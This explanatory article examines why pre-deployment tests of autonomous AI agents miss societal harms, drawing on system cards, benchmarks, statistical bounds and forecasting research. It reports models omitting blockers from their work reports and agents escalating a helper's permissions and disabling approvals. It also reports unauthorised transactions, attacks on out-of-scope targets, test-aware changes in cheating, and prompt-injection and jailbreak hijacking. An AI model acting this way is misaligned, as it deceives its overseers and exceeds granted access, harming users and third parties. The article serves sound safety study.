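# Societal risks of autonomous AI agents that pre-deployment testing may miss

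## What are autonomous AI agents, and where do they act?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. A user might ask an agent to fix a bug, answer a week of customer complaints or buy a train ticket, and the agent then works through the steps without further instruction. Developers test agents before release, but testing a single agent may not reveal the harm that agents can do to people who never used them, or harm that arises only when many agents are operating.

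Definitions of "agent" differ. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as anything that can perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way, which covers a robot arm as well as a shopping program. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses checkable criteria to select the thirty products it catalogues. A product must work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, be able to change something outside the conversation, and handle new, loosely worded tasks. The index also states that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

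A chatbot does not meet the third condition because it only converses. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a computer break-in, where a chatbot can advise a human hacker but a more agentic system could carry out the intrusion itself. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls the first kind of system a "copilot" and the second an "autopilot". The distinction is less clear in products, because the same chat window may answer one request with text and carry out the next by acting on a website. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests have consequences.

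A fixed script, such as a standing order that pays the rent on the first of the month, acts only in ways that a programmer wrote down beforehand. An agent can take what *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) calls "previously undefined actions" to reach a goal. If an airline redesigns its booking form, a booking script breaks, but an agent may find another way to complete the booking. Customers pay for that flexibility, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.

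### One task, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text or images, so it cannot log in to an airline's site or charge a card. The software around the model does those things. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness gives the model its tools, permissions and memory, keeps the logs, and contains any stopping points.

A user might ask an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel for no more than 600 euros, using a card the agent has on file. The harness passes the model the request, a list of available tools (one searches flights, one searches hotels, one makes bookings, one pays) and any stored information about the user, such as the name on their passport. The model first outputs a tool call, which is a short structured request that names the flight search tool and fills in airports and dates.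 The harness checks that the user's permissions cover the call, sends it to the travel site, and adds the result, such as a dozen flights with prices, to the text the model processes next. The model then makes another call. If the cheapest flight lands after midnight, for example, it may search for hotels with late check-in. This loop continues until the model produces a closing message for the user or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or spending.

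A person can step in at several points. The user can set the budget and permissions beforehand, read every call before the harness executes it, require a prompt only before payment, or review the log afterwards. Approving the flight search takes the user's attention and adds little protection, because a search changes nothing in the outside world, while a payment does. Shi and DiFranzo argue that checkpoints belong before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect someone other than the user. They write that a checkpoint after a payment, a sent message or an altered record "records consent too late". The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for a checkpoint, since "your trip is booked" may summarize forty steps without showing which one mattered.

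### How much the person still decides

Staufer and colleagues describe autonomy by the role that remains for the user, on a scale of five levels from earlier research. Applied to the trip, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | The user's role | What happens with the trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | The user picks the flight and the hotel; the agent fills in forms |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan together and divide the steps |
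| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and books, and asks the user about preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent does all the work and stops only before it pays |
| L5 | Observer | The agent books and pays; the user can watch |

Mitchell and colleagues use a different scale, based on what the model controls in the program rather than on the user's role. At the bottom, the program prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model selects a tool and its inputs, then controls how long the program's loop runs. At the top, it writes and executes new code. They want developers to stop short of that last level because they argue that risk to people grows as users give up control, and they think systems that keep some human control offer a better trade-off. An agent's level on one scale does not determine its level on the other. For example, a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs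 is at the top of the second scale, but if it asks for confirmation before each command, its user is an approver on the first.

Under limited supervision, no person approves or watches each action before it takes effect, though there may still be a good deal of checking. Staufer and colleagues examined thirty products as they stood at the end of 2025. Three developer tools asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying, and five products offered a "watch mode" in which the user can follow critical actions live. Two browser agents gave the user no way to take part once a task had begun. Six workplace products could start on their own when an e-mail arrived or a database entry changed, so nobody had to be present. The researchers relied on public documentation and did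 not test the agents' behaviour, so a product may have controls that its maker never described.

More approvals would not always help either. Shi and DiFranzo point out that constant prompts lead to habit and fatigue, until the user clicks "yes" without reading. Approvals also take up human attention, and saving that attention is much of the reason for using an agent.

### The platforms

Code repositories, where programmers share a project's files and their history, suit agents well. An agent can read the files, edit several of them, run the tests and revise its work, and the stored history often makes it possible to restore an earlier version. But an edit may change a team member's work before that person has seen the change.

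An agent's mistakes are harder to reverse in e-mail. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for comment, and the assistant sends it beyond the in-house team. Every step succeeds technically, but the result is a breach of privacy that no later correction can fully undo.

On shopping and booking sites, agents often use the same pages as human customers. Kolt describes how OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser. The site's owner may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no easy way to tell that the visitor is an agent. Staufer and colleagues found six products that imitated ordinary Chrome traffic. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet, its browser agent that can shop, did not identify itself.

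With access to payment services, agents that browse the web can also spend money. A single request can span several platforms. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of "get me a better mobile phone contract", which would involve a price-comparison site, the new provider, the old provider and a transfer from the user's bank account. Through workplace software, agents can also work with customer records, calendars and staff files, which other people rely on and few will think to recheck.

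Agents also act on social networks, including one for AI agents called Moltbook. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), human creators write the configuration files that determine what their Moltbook agents post about and how they respond. Once those agents react to one another, instructions can spread or grow stronger in ways that no single person controls.

### 177,000 tools

Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, examines the tools that developers publish for agents to study how much of agents' activity is reading and how much is acting. Most of the large agent developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a plain-language account of the same research, compares MCP to a universal plug. A program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server. One server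 might give an agent access to a calendar, another to a cryptocurrency wallet.

Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. He kept 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates, selecting genuine servers with clearly described tools, which contained 177,436 tools in total. A language model sorted each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools access and read data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning aids, analyse data. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an e-mail or steering a drone. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled a sample of a hundred tools and agreed with the model's sorting in 81 per cent of cases.

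About half of the available tools can only read information, and 36 per cent can take actions. Action tools' share of downloads, however, rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 (24 per cent in the institute's summary) to 65 per cent in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, which allow a far wider range of actions than a connection to one service. Software and IT work accounted for 67 per cent of tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Payments were a small but fast-growing category, with the number of servers that could execute them rising from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

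Stein calls the results a lower bound on the actions available to agents, because companies also build private connections, keep tools in-house and distribute them through channels he did not search. Some of the higher-stakes tools may be among those. The 65 per cent share, however, could be too high or too low. Download figures existed for only 3,854 of the servers, and they record installations rather than use. Stein's method counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a developer who installs a server just to read files also adds to the count for its editing tools. The data may mostly show what developers were trying out. A large shift towards action is still the natural interpretation, but its exact size is less certain.

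Surveys also suggest that large firms are making more use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above one billion dollars said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. "Scaling" is the respondents' own description and is little evidence of how freely the agents act. Many may be closely supervised. In research by Pan and colleagues that Stein cites, 68 per cent of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

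### When a risk becomes societal

Suppose an agent pays 40 euros too much for the hotel in Lisbon. Its user bears the loss, but can see it on the bill, complain and switch to another product. Suppose instead that one million agents, many of them running on the same model, process the same news about a company and sell its shares within the same minute. Each sale may be reasonable for the user, but together the sales push the price down, and people who have never used an agent lose part of their pension savings.

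The second case is a societal risk, meaning possible harm beyond the agent's own user to third parties, many people at once or shared institutions. A third party is a person or organisation affected by an agent they did not choose to use. The harm can be to just one person, as when a booking agent cancels another passenger's seat. There is less evidence for large-scale harm. Stein discussed "agent bank runs", in which financial agents all withdraw money at the same time, but judged that such structural risks were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised.

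Such risks arise in four places. The first is between agents and people, where *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from agents at work, includes eroded trust, breached workplace norms and users' over-reliance on agents. The second is between an agent and its environment, meaning the systems and organisations in which it acts. An agent may meet its own target while violating a constraint, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that the effects on bank accounts or legal standing can be irreversible. The third is between agents, which can take conflicting actions if they lack rules of coordination, even if each is following its instructions. The fourth is the agent ecosystem, which is the whole population of agents together with the models, tools, platforms, users and firms on which they depend. Almost all the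 products in the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one faulty update could affect a large part of the ecosystem at once.

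## What is tested before release, and what can the tests show?

Developers rely on four main kinds of test before release: capability evaluations, safety benchmarks, red teaming and sandbox trials. The largest AI companies publish many of the results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a recent example.

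A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, including things its developer would not want it to do. Evaluators usually test the model in a harness that gives it tools, though often not the harness customers will use. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could help people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computers or speed up AI research. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones. OpenAI ran similar tests on its newer GPT-6.2 models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine to run code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since better tools or more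 attempts might have succeeded. These tests do not measure how often an agent will use an ability when nobody has asked it to.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of scenarios with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare many models. The simplest benchmarks send the bare model a harmful request and check whether it refuses. Benchmarks for agents put the model in a harness with tools, and a few put several agents together. AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, has 97 tasks in settings such as e-mail, banking and travel, and 629 security cases, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. The security cases test for prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a page, file or message for instructions. For instance, an agent summarizing an e-mail might come across a line asking for the user's bank details and send them.

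In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. They may attack the model alone or the whole product, and they often look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5. In OpenAI's early tests, the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and Infobae reports that the company then adjusted the limits on what the models refuse. A clean result is stronger evidence when the attackers had more skill, access and time.

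A sandbox trial places an agent in a closed environment where it can act without affecting real people or systems. Testers can follow the agent through a whole task and set traps for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that include a broken search tool, to check whether the model deceives users, and a honeypot, which is bait the model should decline to exploit. These trials normally test one model in its harness. The four kinds of test overlap, since most agent benchmarks also run in sandboxes.

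Even within one system card, the thing under test can change from one result to the next. The Opus 5.5 card includes these three:

| Test | What Anthropic ran | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage policy | The model in conversation | How often its responses were harmless |
| Agentic safety | The model in Claude Code and computer use, without the extra safeguards used in production | Help with legitimate security work, refusal of malicious requests |
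| Influence campaign | A variant with reduced safety training | How well it could plan and run a simulated covert operation |

Anthropic tested the variant in the last row, which no customer uses, to learn what the model could do if it did not refuse. In the second row, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Production safeguards might stop some of those requests, so the finished product may be safer than this result suggests. The test also leaves out the tools, data and permissions that each customer will add.

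### From results to a release decision

Grading an agent is harder than grading ordinary software. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a request may have several acceptable answers, and that an unchanged agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. They want testers to examine the whole record of an agent's steps, because many failures are visible only there. The agent from the Lisbon example could book the right trip within budget but, in the process, send the user's passport number to a site that did not need it.

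Huo and colleagues also found no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Developers decide this project by project. In the open-source agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite, only about 7 to 8 per cent of tests cover requirements such as security, privacy, performance and resilience.

A bad test result does not necessarily stop a release. In a section on "blocker deception", OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This matters for users who supervise an agent mainly by reading its final message. OpenAI released the models and said it was investigating the cause.

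Companies also set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, but deciding whether a model's scores meet a threshold takes judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that its later Mythos 5.2 model had not reached the company's higher biological threshold, but asks what score would have reached it. Unless the company specifies that score in advance, outsiders who check the test results still cannot verify its decision about the threshold.

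### Few products publish results of their own

Many companies build agents on models they did not develop, and a system card for the model covers only part of the product. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each product and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. The gaps were largest among workplace products, whose makers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm test its Breeze agents for weaknesses but published neither the methods nor the results. The researchers also found no safety evaluation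 specific to Perplexity's Comet browser, which was among the most autonomous products in the index.

A company may test thoroughly without publishing anything. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Even a willing company may be unable to test everything. The maker of a workplace platform cannot foresee every way customers will use it, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

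### What the benchmarks cover, and whether they agree

Public benchmarks could fill part of this gap, because outsiders can run them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* covers 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Thirty-four use sandboxes, four run real tools in isolated containers, one has a language model imitate the tools, and one uses live systems. Twenty-six give the agent a fixed and limited set of tools, which poorly matches the browser and whole-computer tools whose rapid growth Stein documented. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score.

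Nine benchmarks focus on risks between agents, more than cover any other category of risk. However, all nine use sandboxes and limited tools, and none tests whether one agent's failure spreads to others in a working system. Only three benchmarks cover the wider environment, and they deal almost entirely with physical hazards in simulated homes, so harm to online services is largely unmeasured. No benchmark focuses mainly on robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when a user rewords a request. The researchers also found that nobody had validated benchmark results against data on real incidents.

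The same researchers compared twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the results agreed. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints under pressure to meet a target. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for four of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
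| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 scored worst of the twelve models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but best on AgentDojo. The researchers used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), to measure agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so they found no evidence that the rankings agree.

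Some of that disagreement is to be expected, because refusing a criminal request and ignoring a planted instruction are different skills. InjecAgent also contributes little to the ranking, because ten of the twelve models tied at zero. More surprisingly, three models failed every AgentDojo case and no InjecAgent case, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. The researchers attribute the AgentDojo scores to real vulnerability, but a difference in set-up or scoring could also explain part of the gap. The experiment is too small to show that agent benchmarks in general are unrelated, but it is a good reason not to call an agent "safe" based on one score.

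### A thousand clean runs

If a developer runs an agent through a good test 1,000 times and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Assuming the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.3%, or 3 failures per 1,000 runs.

If the agent fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs have no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. If the true rate were higher, n runs would include at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

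For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3 per cent. If the agent then handles a million tasks a day, the test result is compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day, though the real number may be much lower, or zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day at that volume, the developer would need about three million clean runs.

Published samples can be much smaller than 1,000. The ten models that scored zero on InjecAgent were tested on 50 cases each. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6 per cent, and the researchers' slightly different formula gives 7 per cent.

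The calculation also depends on the testers noticing every failure. If their grading method catches only half of the failures, the bound for 1,000 apparently clean runs doubles to 0.6 per cent. The runs may not be independent either. A developer who runs the same 50 scenarios 20 times each has 1,000 runs but has learned about only 50 situations. The bound also gives every failure the same weight, so an unnecessary notification counts as much as a payment to the wrong account.

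The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the test runs resemble real use. A thousand bookings without a failure on a mock travel site put no limit on how often an agent will fail when it meets a fraudulent site, a half-finished booking or a user who changes their mind. The assumption also fails if a model changes its behaviour when it detects that it is being tested.

### Forecasting from near misses

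A test that finds no failures can still provide information about the risk of failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to predict failures at large scale from a small test in which none had occurred. They start from the fact that a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. One prompt may produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts and another once in a hundred, but both will probably look safe if the tester tries each only once.

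Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a specified behaviour. They can sample many answers or, when the behaviour is writing a particular sentence, calculate the probability directly from the model. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

Suppose that the strongest prompt in a hundred works once in 1,000 attempts, a probability of 10⁻³, and the strongest in a thousand works once in 100, or 10⁻². The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. The method's assumption is that each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by another third, to about 1.33 for 10,000 prompts and 0.89 for 100,000. The strongest of 100,000 prompts would then work about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the strongest of the thousand in the original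 test.

The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. They can then estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be, what fraction of prompts will exceed a chosen danger level, or how likely at least one failure is across all of them.

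They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the risk from the single worst prompt, across all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The average error for these worst-prompt forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 50, though the large errors were mostly on very small probabilities. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release, and the method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

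In another experiment, the researchers varied a model's background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to choose the bad option were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that what a model picks from two options may differ from what it does during an open-ended task.

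The experiments covered single prompts and answers, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps. If each of 40 steps independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, about 4 per cent of runs would contain a failure. Repeating a long task hundreds of times also takes far more computation than sampling a prompt hundreds of times. The forecasts extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while popular models handle billions of requests a day. Each forecast line rested on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can skew it.

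The method also requires testers to specify in advance which behaviour they are looking for, so it cannot forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. It also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest using records of past use or small trial releases to make test prompts more like real ones, but attackers adapt and users find new purposes for a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI based a forecast of misaligned behaviour on simulated internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. That brings the test closer to real work, but OpenAI's staff may use an agent quite differently from its customers.

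## Why can an agent pass its tests and still cause harm?

The argument that a tested agent may still cause harm has three premises:

1. Tests sample some of the conditions in which an agent might run.
2. Release changes those conditions.
3. Some harms depend on the conditions that changed.

If all three are true, passing the tests does not rule those harms out. This does not establish how likely the harms are. Testing is still useful, because developers can fix the faults it reveals.

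Every test uses particular tasks, tools and time limits, and the 3/n bound on an agent's failure rate applies only to runs that resemble them. How far deployment departs from those conditions varies. Little changes when a firm builds an agent for one narrow job and releases it with the tools, data and instructions it had in testing. When a developer sells a general agent to thousands of customers, everything except the model may change. A benchmark score also covers little of the longer chain that Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, which includes data collection, infrastructure and the decisions people make with the output as well as the model.

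The third premise needs evidence, because a change in conditions would not matter if the agent behaved the same way in all of them. Some comes from developers' own tests. OpenAI ran its models in realistic workplace applications, first without and then with a policy that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of cases without the policy and 7.4 per cent with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, while its rate of data leaks stayed about the same (4.3 and 4.5 per cent). The effect of the same change in instructions therefore varied with the model and the kind of harm.

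The UK AI Security Institute found a similar dependence when it gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. The agent attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its brief did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when the brief excluded it more explicitly. An agent may therefore behave less safely for a customer whose brief is vaguer than the tester's.

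### From the test to the outside world

Customers add tools that they build themselves, and a tester does not have those tools or the files and accounts they open. Optional tools are easier to test. If customers can switch 20 of them on or off, there are 2²⁰ possible sets, or just over a million, but most of these differ in ways that do not matter, and a tester could try all 190 pairs and all 1,140 groups of three.

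Permissions can also grow while an agent works. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. The agent enabled every available action on the helper's chat, source-control and task-system connections, turned off approval for individual actions, and then scheduled the helper to run. Checking the original agent's permissions would have revealed little about the helper's.

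Memory makes an agent's behaviour depend on its past. A test usually starts from a known state, while an agent in use may carry months of notes from earlier sessions. In *Agents of Chaos*, a red-teaming exercise discussed in a Mint opinion article, 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking six agents that had e-mail accounts, persistent memory and control of a computer. One attacker planted a fake governance document and kept control of an agent across several sessions. A test that wipes the memory after each task would miss that failure.

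Some failures also take time to appear. Agents in the same exercise ran in resource-consuming loops for nine days, while Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days in total to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. Short tests can catch loops that begin early, but they reveal little about slow drift or costs that build up overnight.

People also change their behaviour after a system is released. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that users in 2016 quickly used in ways its makers had not intended. Attackers have a stronger motive to adapt, and they can try again. OpenAI's automated prompt-injection attacks failed 99.79 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, used 1,810 selected attacks and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed in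 8.5 per cent of scenarios for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's and Gray Swan's results are compatible because the attacks differ and Gray Swan's figure accounts for repeated attempts. Neither test covers attacks that people will invent after studying the released product.

Other harms are too small to notice in any one case. Suppose a recruitment agent invites 50 per cent of applicants from one group to an interview, and 49 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another. A tester would need about 39,000 applicants from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In a benchmark of a few hundred cases, the gap would be indistinguishable from chance. If employers then use the agent on five million applicants from the second group, about 50,000 of them miss an interview they would have had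 at the first group's rate, and none of them can tell from a rejection letter that this happened.

### One retry a second

Behavior that is harmless in one agent can also cause harm when many copies act at once. Suppose a booking site can handle 1,000 requests a second, and an agent retries a failed booking after one second. In the test, a mock site fails twice and accepts the third attempt. The user gets the trip, the site receives three requests instead of one, and the grader records a success.

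Suppose that after release, 100,000 copies of the agent are making bookings when the real site briefly goes down. One second later they all retry, but the site can complete only 1,000 bookings a second. If it could reject the rest without using any capacity, it would finish all the bookings in 100 seconds. But rejecting requests also takes work, and an overloaded site often starts more requests than it can complete. Those requests time out, and the agents treat them as failures and retry a second later. The site may stay down long after the original fault has gone, including for customers who have never used an agent.

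Every copy of the agent follows the same retry rule that passed the test, so their combined requests can cause harm even if the copies never communicate. Programmers know how to prevent this by making each copy wait longer after each failure, add a random delay, and give up after a few attempts. A tester who thought of the problem could find it in the log of a single run by multiplying the request rate by the expected number of copies. But testers have no reason to do this calculation if the test grades only one booking at a time.

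*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The paper discusses agents inside one organisation, such as a personnel agent that hands new employees over to IT and payroll agents. One manager can change all of those agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that meet across organisations, where failures can arise that no single organisation's controls reach. In the booking example, the site's owner can limit traffic but cannot rewrite the retry rule, and the agent's developer, who can rewrite it, may not know that it caused an outage.

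### When a model recognises the test

Testers with enough time and money can reproduce many of the conditions of real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. If a model acts differently because it recognises a test, its behaviour may change after release, when it is no longer being tested.

Researchers measure test awareness in three main ways. They can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition the model does not write down. They can look for signs of awareness inside the model, which requires access that outsiders rarely have. Or they can show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test.

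*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) took the last approach with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of twelve models answered up to five questions about every transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test. The paper then reported each model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three company families had the highest AUROC in its family.

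These scores measure what a model can do when asked, and it may do less unprompted. Agents' coding and tool work made up 44 per cent of the real transcripts but only 24 per cent of the test transcripts, so a model could get some answers right just by telling a coding session from a quiz question. Differences between the models that wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in those transcripts' scores, and Claude's looked the most natural to every judge.

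System cards and company studies more often report recognition that occurs without prompting. The newest rates vary widely:

| Reported by | What the researchers counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, for Apollo Research | Red-team runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated | GPT-5.5: 27.7%; GPT-6 Astra: 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
| OpenAI | Simulated internal coding tasks with signs of awareness in the reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8%; GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
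| Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) | Runs of six OpenAI models whose reasoning mentioned being evaluated | In a safety test: 57.0–83.7%; in real use: 4.6–23.5% |
| cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* | Audit transcripts in which internal signals tied awareness to a choice the model made | Opus 5: 32%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.2: 43% |

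The rows are not comparable because their tasks and definitions differ. Within the rows that compare models, the newer ones show more test awareness. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. That finding came from Neo Research and covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

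Models probably recognize tests more often than counts based on their written reasoning indicate. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was "not always verbalized", and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied internally distinguished tests from real use.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model could notice a test and still behave the same way, so the rates at which models notice tests do not alone show that a test has misled anyone. The evidence on whether noticing a test changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. Anthropic likewise saw "only modest behavioral effects" in Opus 4.8.

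Other results point to larger effects in some settings. For a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Anthropic tried the reverse on Claude Opus 4.6 by damping the model's internal signals of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with misuse. Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises a misuse attempt, in which case it would be just as suspicious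 of a real one.

Awareness of being tested can also make an agent look worse than it is. The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models heed warnings, and compared the results with similar situations from real use of Codex. As Infobae reports, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where they correctly inferred the aim, but in only 22.8 per cent of runs where they thought it was a test of resistance to planted instructions, presumably because they treated the warning itself as a plant. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample.

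So nobody can correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from a safety score, since even the direction of the error may differ from one test to the next. cheema complains that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published how often awareness shaped a choice but not the direction or size of its effect on behaviour.

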